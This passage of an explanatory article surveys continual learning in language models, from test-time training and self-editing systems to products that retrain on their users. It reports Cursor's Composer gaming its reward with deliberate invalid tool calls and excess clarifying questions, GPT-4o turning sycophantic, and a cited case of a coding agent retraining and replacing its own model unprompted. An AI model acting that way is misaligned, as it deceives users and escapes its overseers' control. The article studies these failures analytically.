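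Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, tested the in-place method on questions about long chat histories. It raised an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy from 33.4% to 33.6%. They then used the benchmark's answer key to vary how strongly each chunk changed the weights. Strengthening the updates from chunks that contained the answer raised accuracy to 37.8%, while strengthening updates from irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. Both research groups were promoting rival methods. Still, the experiment shows that irrelevant text can lower accuracy within a single session, and a system that saved all its updates would save the harmful ones too.

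Fast weights also have trouble retaining facts as later updates change the weights. Kim and Kothari added a training exercise that asked about a fact only after at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes to the simulated world described in the text. Some answers had to reflect a change, such as a key moved from the pantry to the bedroom. On a reasoning benchmark with long distracting passages, a model with fast weights scored 31.1% after this training, compared with 25.6% for the same model trained only on next-token prediction. Kim and Kothari note that part of the gain may come from practice at answering questions rather than from the delay.

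### Titans and Nested Learning: parts that change at different speeds

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a Google design that combines three kinds of memory. It handles recent text with attention over a limited window, older text with a small neural network that changes as it reads, and knowledge about the task with a set of "persistent memory" weights. The name "persistent memory" is misleading here, because those weights stay fixed during use and so hold nothing from the session.

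The middle part, the long-term memory, learns to link one internal representation of the text with another instead of predicting the next token. It treats a large gradient as a sign that the input is surprising and worth storing. A single surprise can leave the gradient small afterwards, so the memory would miss what follows an important moment. The update therefore carries some of each change forward:

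M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t, where S_t = a·S_{t−1} − b·∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M is the memory's weights, x_t is the current input, and a and b are numbers that the model adjusts to suit the input. If a surprising token changes the weights by 0.4 and a is 0.5, the weights still change by 0.2 and 0.1 on the next two tokens, even if those tokens aren't surprising. When the subject changes, the model can limit this carryover by setting a close to zero. A separate decay term gradually clears old contents from the memory.

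Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans works on texts of more than 2 million tokens and finds hidden details better than the models they compared it with. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes the results as hard to reproduce, because the original publication came without code and left several design choices unclear. Tandon and colleagues tested a model built similarly to Titans, though not Titans itself, and it found a hidden pass-key at 128,000 tokens only 1% of the time.

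*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a range of update speeds. Its prototype, Hope, replaces the usual MLP with a chain of MLPs, each of which updates at its own interval. If the intervals were 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens, then over a text of 8,192 tokens the fastest MLP would update 512 times, the middle one 32 times and the slowest twice. An ordinary Transformer is the special case of a single MLP that never updates in use. The team argues that the chain reduces forgetting, because a slower MLP may still hold what a faster one has overwritten.

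According to IBM, Hope predicted text better than a standard Transformer in Google's published results, and Hope and Titans beat several rivals at retrieving details from long texts. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results do not solve forgetting.

### What happens to the changes at the end

The published designs treat the end of a text in similar ways, with some uncertainty about Hope.

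| System | What changes during a text | What happens when the text ends |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | The next text starts from W₀ |
| In-Place TTT | Last matrix of selected MLPs | The software restores the pre-trained matrix |
| TTT-NTP | Last matrix of selected MLPs | The software restores the original matrix after each answer |
| Titans | Long-term memory and its running total | The memory goes back to its trained starting state |
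| Hope | MLPs at several speeds | In one variant, each quicker MLP restarts when its own stretch of text ends; the formulas for the other two set a starting state but no moment of return |

TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP are designed to keep the reset. Feng and colleagues restore the matrix so that information from one document does not leak into the next. *ATLAS* (2025) describes memories like the one in Titans as "test time memorization" rather than "test time training", because typically no lasting skill remains after the software clears the memory.

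Nested Learning aims instead for systems that do not separate training from use. It argues that the two are separate only because nothing carries knowledge from the parts of a model that update quickly to those that update slowly. Its evaluations include learning a new language, learning new categories in sequence and answering questions about an unfamiliar collection of texts. The paper does not present these as tests across separate user sessions, so the results are not evidence that Hope retains anything from one session to the next.

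### Two ways to remove the reset

One small change would be to save the fast weights at the end of a session and load them at the start of the next. The payroll assistant would then begin its second session with w = 0.88 and a 71% expectation of DD. Each customer would have a separate lineage. The 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E has 88 million fast weights, which would take about 176 megabytes per customer at two bytes each. Goodhart's worry that a continuously learning model could "behave differently for different users" applies here, and such differences raise problems of security and consistency.

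The saved weights may not work well. Training for TTT-E2E simulates updates on one text at a time, always starting from W₀ and taking at most 128 steps. After a hundred saved sessions of full length, the weights would be 12,800 steps from W₀, far more than in training. The In-Place update also has no term that shrinks old changes, so they would keep accumulating.

The other change would be to add part of what the model learned in a session to the starting values that all users share, for example with W₀ ← W₀ + c(W_T − W₀), where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1, the payroll session would move the shared starting value from 0 to 0.088. The software could still reset every session, but to a point that users had moved. This would be like a change in the body entering the germ line. A developer who checked only that the reset still worked would miss the change, and would also need to compare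 W₀ with the reference checkpoint.

Researchers have published work in both directions. Tandon and colleagues cite a study in which a robot arm trained itself on video of its own workstation, and its performance improved much more when the researchers did not reset the weights along the way. They also cite similar work on dividing video images into objects. In continuous video, unlike a series of conversations with strangers, each frame closely resembles the one before, and what the robot learned a minute ago is probably still true. Google's proposal of a scheduled "sleep" phase, described earlier, comes closest to folding, since it writes recent lessons into slower-changing weights. Self-editing systems store their changes from the outset.

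## Self-editing systems: weights and code that keep their changes

A self-editing system produces changes to itself and saves them. In SEAL, a language model writes the material for its own further training. In a design published in November 2026, a model changes its weights directly by writing short programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the weights fixed and rewrites the code around them. How far each design departs from a frozen checkpoint depends on who proposes a change, who accepts it, whether later versions inherit it and whether anyone can restore an earlier version.

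### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Training a model on a document is a poor way to teach it what the document says. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on single passages of text, then asked it questions about each passage without showing it the text. Accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 32.7% without that training. Their method, SEAL, first has the model rewrite the passage into better training text, and uses reinforcement learning to improve the rewriting.

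An update starts with a passage and a request to list its implications. If the payroll assistant read "files created before 2019 store the day first", it might write that 03/04 in a 2015 file means 3 April. This new text is called a self-edit. Software then fine-tunes the model on it:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the current weights, SE is the self-edit, SFT is supervised fine-tuning and θ′ is the updated weights. This step, the inner loop, trains only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones.

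The outer loop trains the model to write more useful self-edits. The model writes five for each of 50 passages. The software applies each self-edit separately, starting from the same weights θ every time, and tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It does this three times per self-edit, then keeps the best self-edit for each passage and trains the model to produce those 50. Each self-edit contributes r × ∇log P(SE | passage) to the update, where r is 1 if the self-edit was kept and 0 otherwise, so the step is ordinary fine-tuning on the 50 that were kept. One round takes 750 cycles of training and testing, or about six hours on two H100 chips. The team ran two rounds.

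The software discards all the edited copies θ′. The next version of the model is better at writing training text, but it retains the contents of the 50 passages only by accident.

| What the model trained on | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
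| The passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Zweiger and colleagues report 47.0% accuracy with SEAL, compared with 33.5% after training on the bare passage. Nearly half of that gain comes from having the model write out the passage's implications before the outer loop trains it. The outer loop adds 7.3 points for single passages, but only 2.8 points when the model learns 200 passages together. SEAL wrote slightly better training text than GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI.

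In another experiment, the self-edit was a list of settings. A model with 1 billion weights saw a few examples of a visual puzzle and chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the kinds of altered examples to add, such as resized grids. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the team had picked puzzles that this kind of training could solve. With fixed settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL allows only data and settings, which go into a fixed update method.

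To test whether the model could make successive edits, Zweiger and colleagues gave it a series of passages. The model edited its weights after each passage, keeping the changes from earlier edits, and the team then retested it on all the earlier passages. Over eight updates, accuracy on those passages gradually fell but did not collapse. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this decline, because its reward depends only on questions about the new passage. The experiment also had no step for rejecting bad edits.

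The reward also requires questions with known answers, which everyday documents don't usually include. The team suggests that the model could write the questions itself. SEAL could then learn from any text, but a model that misread a passage might write questions that confirm the misreading.

### Rewriting the weights directly

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the preprint that the Rio Times reported on, removed the training step. The team gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a Python session in which it could read and change a copy of its own weights. The software blocked gradients and optimizers, so every new value had to come from code the model wrote. Each session allowed 200 code runs and 20 requests to run the copy, either to answer practice problems or to record its internal activity.

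Each session begins with a diagnosis of how the model did on 256 math practice problems. In one session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% of the answers reached the limit before finishing, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model's output described its reasoning as sound but too long-winded. The model then ran code to compare the average internal activity in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and calculated the direction u from one average to the other.

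Its edit weakened that direction slightly in the two matrices through which the network's layer 8 writes its output:

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

If the part of the output along u was 2.00 before the edit, it is 1.90 afterwards, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. The model had already tried similar edits in later layers and dropped them because they mostly did harm in paired tests, in which the edited and original weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The layer 8 edit did better than the original weights in all three of its tests. On 490 problems that no session had seen, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%.

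The larger gains came after the team added a check. They reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not read during the session. When the model had an edit ready, the software compared the edited and original weights once on 256 of those problems and reported the result. The model then answered "submit" or "withdraw". The team ran eight sessions this way. Three ended with no edit to check, and the table shows the other five.

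| Session | Edit | Gain in the check, in points | Outcome | Gain on 490 unseen problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise one setting, the time-step bias, by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | Submitted | 0.5 (could be chance) |
| 2 | Subtract a measured direction in the last layer | 6.6 | Submitted | 4.0 |
| 5 | Change a decay rate in one layer | 0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 6 | Change a decay rate in 9 layers | 0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
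| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | Submitted | 6.6 |

The data support the reported gain of 6.6 points. The model answered each of the 490 problems eight times, and accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 8.1 points for the gain. The session 8 edit was the best of three submitted, but picking the best of three could not produce a gain that far from zero by chance. It is less clear that the model became better at mathematics, because fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit and the test problems came from the same pool as the practice problems. The edit may mostly have corrected a fault in how the model ends its answers, which is useful but narrower than learning something new.

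Fan and colleagues also write that the model's accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. But the edits did not accumulate, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The software compared each edit only with the original model, not with the edit it would replace. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%.

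The check also ranked the edits badly, scoring session 2's edit well above session 8's, although session 8's did better on the unseen problems. One possible reason is that the check allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final test allowed 16,384. A company that used such a check to decide which edit to release would have stopped two useless edits but might have shipped the second-best one.

The smaller models in the same family had no such check. The 2-billion-weight model never made an edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to itself, failed every test and withdrew at the last moment. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-edit appears with scale, but each smaller model had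 only one complete session on its own weights, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

In a separate test, the team overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. They then gave the copy to an undamaged instance and told it that some of the values were corrupt. The instance found that the largest weight in one matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, compared with at most about 162 times in any other matrix. It wrote code to cap the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. This raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

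The repair did not reset the model, because none of the repaired values in the damaged rows matched the originals, and the rows were no more similar to the originals than random numbers would be. A repaired model can therefore pass many of its old tests and still differ from the model the developer tested. Only a saved checkpoint, like the frozen amoeba spores, could restore the original.

Fan and colleagues kept the original weights, and each edit is a few lines of code that an engineer can read and undo. This makes the edits easier to inspect than most kinds of update, although an engineer can't tell from "add 0.5 to this setting in 48 layers" why the change helps. They recommend that people test every version a model makes of itself for safety as well as skill, and that a person confirm it before use.

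### The Darwin Gödel Machine: new code around a frozen model

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are not practical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents. Each agent combines a frozen language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most experiments, with Python code that supplies its tools, prompts and working procedure. Only the code changes, so the system is a continual learner only in the broad sense.

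The run starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each round, fixed software picks a parent from the archive. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The software tests the resulting child on ten programming tasks and gives it more tasks if it does well. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't score higher than its parent.

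An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and has ten children, and another solves 30% and has two. Dividing score by children gives 5 and 15, so the weaker agent is about three times as likely to be chosen. The real formula is slightly different, and no agent's chance reaches zero. The procedure borrows from Darwin, but that doesn't settle whether such an archive evolves in the biological sense.

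After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is more trustworthy, because a search that keeps the best of many agents on 50 tasks will partly pick agents that got lucky on those tasks. The SWE-bench score has the same weakness, but the agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it, so much of the improvement was real.

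Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. When the original agent made all the modifications, so that improved agents never modified themselves, progress soon tapered off. Without an archive, each change built on the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. In the full run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended the lineage that led to the best agent.

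Improvements in code also survive a change of model. When the team replaced the frozen model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. In this respect, tools and procedures written as code are more like text notes than weight updates.

The agents could not modify the software that keeps the archive and picks parents. Other systems have loosened this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so an agent can count as promising even if its own score is ordinary.

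### Who accepts a change, and who can undo it

| | SEAL | Direct rewriting | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights, by fine-tuning | Weights, by code the model writes | The agent's code |
| Who proposes a change | The model | The model | The parent agent |
| Who accepts it | During training, a score on prepared questions; in the stream of passages, nobody | The model, after seeing the result of a test it cannot read in advance | Fixed software, if the child runs and can still edit code |
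| Do later versions inherit it? | Yes, in the stream of passages | No, each session starts from the original weights | Yes, a child starts from its parent's code |
| Can an earlier version come back? | Only if the developer saves the weights or keeps the adapters separate | Yes, the original weights are kept | Yes, the archive holds every admitted agent |

Only SEAL's stream of passages comes close to losing the reset, because its weight changes accumulate and nothing rejects a bad one. It was also the shortest experiment. In the direct-rewriting sessions, every version is one edit away from the original weights, so drift cannot build up. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds long lineages, but old agents stay in the archive and the run can branch from them at any time. The researchers can also restore an old agent easily because they have a record of every code change.

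All three acceptance tests measure skill at answering questions, doing mathematics or writing code. An edit that raised the score would pass even if it also weakened a refusal to write malware. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

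Researchers built the editing loop on purpose in these three projects. But *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security firm Irregular in September 2026, describes the firm's controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being instructed to.

### Two limits on learning without end

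SEAL's falling scores are a mild case of catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even in a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂. This model's answer to an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. Python tasks have the input (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the model gives. Rust tasks have the input (1, 0) and the right answer is 0, but the model gives 1. Training on Rust alone changes only w₁, because w₂ has no effect on the Rust answer, so the weights end up at (0, 1). The Rust answer is now correct, but the Python answer has dropped from 2 to 1.

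The weights (0, 2) would have got both right. Training on Rust alone doesn't find them, because nothing in the Rust data shows that w₂ should rise to make up for the change in w₁. One remedy is to mix in old Python examples, which is the purpose of the rehearsal step in Google's sleep proposal. Another, called a null-space constraint, is to allow only changes that keep the Python answer the same. In this example, w₂ must then rise by exactly as much as w₁ falls, which leads to (0, 2). Zweiger and colleagues suggest that SEAL could adopt this constraint, or a reward that penalises worse performance on earlier tasks, but they did not test either.

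The constraint limits later learning. With two weights, protecting the Python input leaves one direction in which the model can still change, and protecting a second, different input leaves none, so the model can learn nothing more. A large model has far more of these directions, but a single lineage that must keep everything it has ever learned has fewer left after each lesson.

Besides forgetting old skills, a network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. The standard demonstration is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained an image-recognition network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model, even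 though the later tasks were no harder. Over time, many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, so they no longer took part in learning.

Continual backpropagation, which Rich Sutton helped develop, gives a small fraction of the least-used units new random weights as training goes on. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn throughout a series of tasks. They were small by present standards and started from random weights, so it is uncertain how soon a large pre-trained language model would lose this ability without the method.

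None of the three self-editing projects could have detected loss of plasticity. SEAL made only eight updates in a row, the direct-rewriting sessions did not build on one another, and the weights inside the Darwin Gödel Machine were frozen. Test-time training avoids the problem by discarding its fast weights after each text. Training each new generation from fresh random weights also avoids it, because units that stopped learning in the old model are not carried into the new one. A company that kept updating the same model for years would need a substitute for that reset, such as continual backpropagation, which in effect resets a few units at a time.

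## Deployed products that retrain on their users

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or advertisements a person sees, have kept learning from their users after release for years. More recently, Cursor did the same with a language model that writes code, and OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of a ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days. These products learn from far more people than the self-editing experiments did, but nearly all public information about them comes from the companies that sell them.

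### Recommenders that update every minute

People's interests change quickly, so a recommender that learned from last month's clicks is soon out of date. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to keep up. The model first trains on stored records, much as a language model does, and continues training on live traffic after release. Some machines answer users' requests, while others hold a training copy of the weights. When a viewer clicks on or likes something, software combines that action with the data the system had about the viewer and the item to make one training example. The system updates the training copy on that example and later sends the new weights to the machines that answer requests.

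These models take up several terabytes, mostly because they hold a separate row of numbers for every user and every item. About once a minute, ByteDance sends out only the rows that recent activity has changed. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 changed rows total about 400 megabytes. The layers that all users share change more slowly, so the company sends them once a day.

Frequent updates made predictions more accurate. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks an advertisement somebody clicked above one that nobody clicked, so guessing would score 50%. On a public dataset covering seven days of advertising, a model that kept learning scored 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour, while a model that stopped learning scored about 79.4%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continued learning raised this score by 14% to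 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the live gain was so much larger, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

The system saves a snapshot once a day in case a machine fails. Restoring the snapshot brings back yesterday's weights, including everything the model had learned from users up to then. Liu and colleagues describe no tests that new weights must pass before they reach users. This may be reasonable for a recommender, because one poor suggestion does little harm and the next minute's clicks can correct it, although clicks can't correct a fault that makes people click more.

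### When a system changes the people it learns from

A recommender that learns from clicks also affects what people click on next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any case in which an algorithm's output changes the mix of data it later receives. The effect can be welcome, as when a driver heeds a collision warning and avoids the predicted crash.

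A recommender can also improve its score by changing its audience. Suppose half of a news site's readers care only about sport, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half have wider interests, and it predicts their clicks correctly 60% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If a stream of sports headlines drives away readers in the second group until they make up a tenth of the audience, accuracy rises to 87%, although the system predicts no individual reader any better. It could also raise its accuracy by changing what the remaining readers like.

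Whether training rewards a recommender for cultivating its audience depends on the learning procedure. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a program that repeatedly chooses between two actions. "Defect" earns half a point more than "cooperate" on the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next step. They set the program to learn only from the current step's reward, so it should defect, just as a recommender should predict today's clicks without cultivating its audience for tomorrow. With ordinary training, the program almost always defected. Then they added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, partly because copies that happened to cooperate had collected their delayed points by the time the software compared scores.

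Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news site. With population-based training, accuracy rose sooner, and both the readers' interests and the make-up of the audience changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. They also tried rotating the copies among separate environments so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked well in the simple tests but badly in the news simulation.

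The simulation assumes that reading an article increases interest in its topic, so it can't show how much real recommenders change people. But it is a reason to look closely at how companies choose between versions. Comparing versions on live users and keeping the one with better metrics loosely resembles population-based training. If a company measures satisfaction only among the users who stay, a version that drives away the people it serves worst could score best.

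### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor first trained a model on live user data for Tab, the feature of its coding tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor had data on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, each retraining cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a larger share of them.

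Composer, Cursor's own language model, does longer jobs in which it reads a project's files, runs commands and changes the code. Developers mostly train such models in simulated projects. Software can copy a programmer's computer closely, but simulating the programmer, who may give vague instructions and change her mind halfway, is much harder. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate her.

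*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL) to retrain its Composer model on its users. Cursor serves a checkpoint to them and collects billions of tokens from their sessions. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded responses more likely. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If no result has dropped significantly, the new checkpoint replaces the old one for people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. The cycle takes about five hours.

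The speed is meant to keep the rewards relevant to the current model. Each reward is for a response that a particular checkpoint wrote. If the payroll assistant has already stopped making a certain kind of edit, a week-old complaint about such an edit is of little use for training it. Jackson and colleagues therefore want the data to come from the model being trained, or from one nearly identical to it. They warn that stale data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them.

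Cursor used an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, to measure how retraining affected Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delay fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before, the share fell to about 9.7%. Gains that small can be real and worth having, but Cursor's post does not give the number of users, the margin of error, the length of the test or the number of updates between the two versions. Readers therefore can't tell how much one update contributes or whether the gains keep accumulating.

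The release gate seems to be mainly a test of coding. CursorBench consists of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists further tests of code quality, following instructions and handling vague requests or interruptions. None of the tests it lists checks whether the model still refuses to write malware, though the five-hourly tests may include others. The team also revises CursorBench regularly to keep up with changes in programmers' work, so anyone who wanted to measure drift over several months would have to keep running the old version too.

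### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Training on a reward strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour the designers did not want. Researchers call such unwanted behaviour reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of it in live training.

The first concerned tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been removing examples with an invalid tool call from the training data. Suppose the model succeeds at a hard kind of task 30% of the time, and that a success earns +1 and a failure −1. A genuine attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call gets no reward or penalty. Training makes genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, invalid calls become more likely. Cursor says Composer ended up making them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.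 Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples. It does not explain in its post how the team noticed the problem.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it never wrote could not count against it. Composer began responding to risky requests with clarifying questions. A question is often the right answer to a vague request, but the reward never penalized asking too many, so the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

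If the share of sessions with an edit fell by 1% at every update, too little to notice in any one comparison, it would be down by about 40% after 50 updates, or around ten days at Cursor's pace. Other measures might improve at the same time. Suppose an assistant edits code for 80 easy tasks and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, or 82 out of 100. If it instead asks a question on ten of the risky tasks, users keep 77 edits out of 90, so the percentage rises to 86% even though users have fewer good edits. Cursor does not state whether its 2.28% is a percentage of this kind, or whether the A/B test came before or after the fix.

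Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulated training, but also harder to get away with. A simulated test records a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. Cursor's later experience supports the point about simulated training. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how that model, asked to rebuild a deleted feature, recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file, and how Cursor needed monitoring tools to find out.

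Still, users can complain only about what they notice. A programmer will notice when an assistant stops editing, but may not notice when its code becomes less secure. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both exploits arose where the reward failed to do so.

### GPT-4o: users who rewarded the fault

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

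OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including correctness and safety. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever ratings make up more than 40% of the reward, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

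Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the positive signals from users. The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a notice on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

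The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, add tests for sycophancy and try some updates on volunteers first.

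OpenAI had reason to play the failure down, so its admission that it overruled its own testers is fairly believable. Its explanation of the cause is weaker evidence. The company called that explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

### One version for everyone

All these products give their users the same current version, but they differ in how far each update builds on the last.

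| | ByteDance's recommenders | Composer 1.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often users get new weights | Every minute for user and item rows, daily for shared layers | As often as every five hours | Five major updates in about a year |
| Where an update starts | The current weights | The current checkpoint | Apparently a pre-trained base model |
| Checks the company describes | None | Mostly coding tests, including CursorBench | Offline and safety tests, expert trials, an A/B test |
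| What the company can go back to | Yesterday's snapshot | Not stated | The previous version |

ByteDance's recommenders and Composer 1.5 are each a single shared lineage. It is less clear whether GPT-4o is one, because OpenAI describes applying new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a pre-trained base model for each update. If OpenAI starts from the same base every time, successive versions inherit a training recipe rather than one another's weights, and a mistake in one version carries over only if the recipe does.

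Composer's instances return to a common checkpoint every few hours, but successive checkpoints can drift away from the original model. Skills that Cursor's users seldom need or that its reward doesn't measure could decline, as in the single-cell amoeba lines. Cursor has published nothing that would show whether this has happened.

Frequent updates also make it harder to go back to an earlier version. OpenAI took about three days from the start of its rollout to recognise the problem, and Composer could pass through 14 checkpoints in that time. Cursor would have to work out which checkpoint introduced a fault, and going back would undo every update since.

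Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, which would create separate lineages. Each version would have fewer sessions to learn from, which matters because the rewards are so noisy. None of these companies describes merging instances that have learned separately.

### Whether Cursor kept the five-hour loop

*Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates the post by Jackson and colleagues to 26 March. Cursor released Composer 2 the same month, building it from Kimi K2.5 rather than from Composer 1.5's weights. Kimi K2.5 is an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor trained it further on code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, against 44.2% for Composer 1.5. A company that can gain that much from a better starting model and more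 training has good reason to stop building on even a successful model.

Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5 again, not from Composer 2. Neither Cursor's report on Composer 2 nor its announcement of Composer 2.5 mentions training on live sessions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes only simulated sessions. This doesn't establish that Cursor stopped training on live ones, because both of its documents cover building a model before release, and live training begins afterwards.

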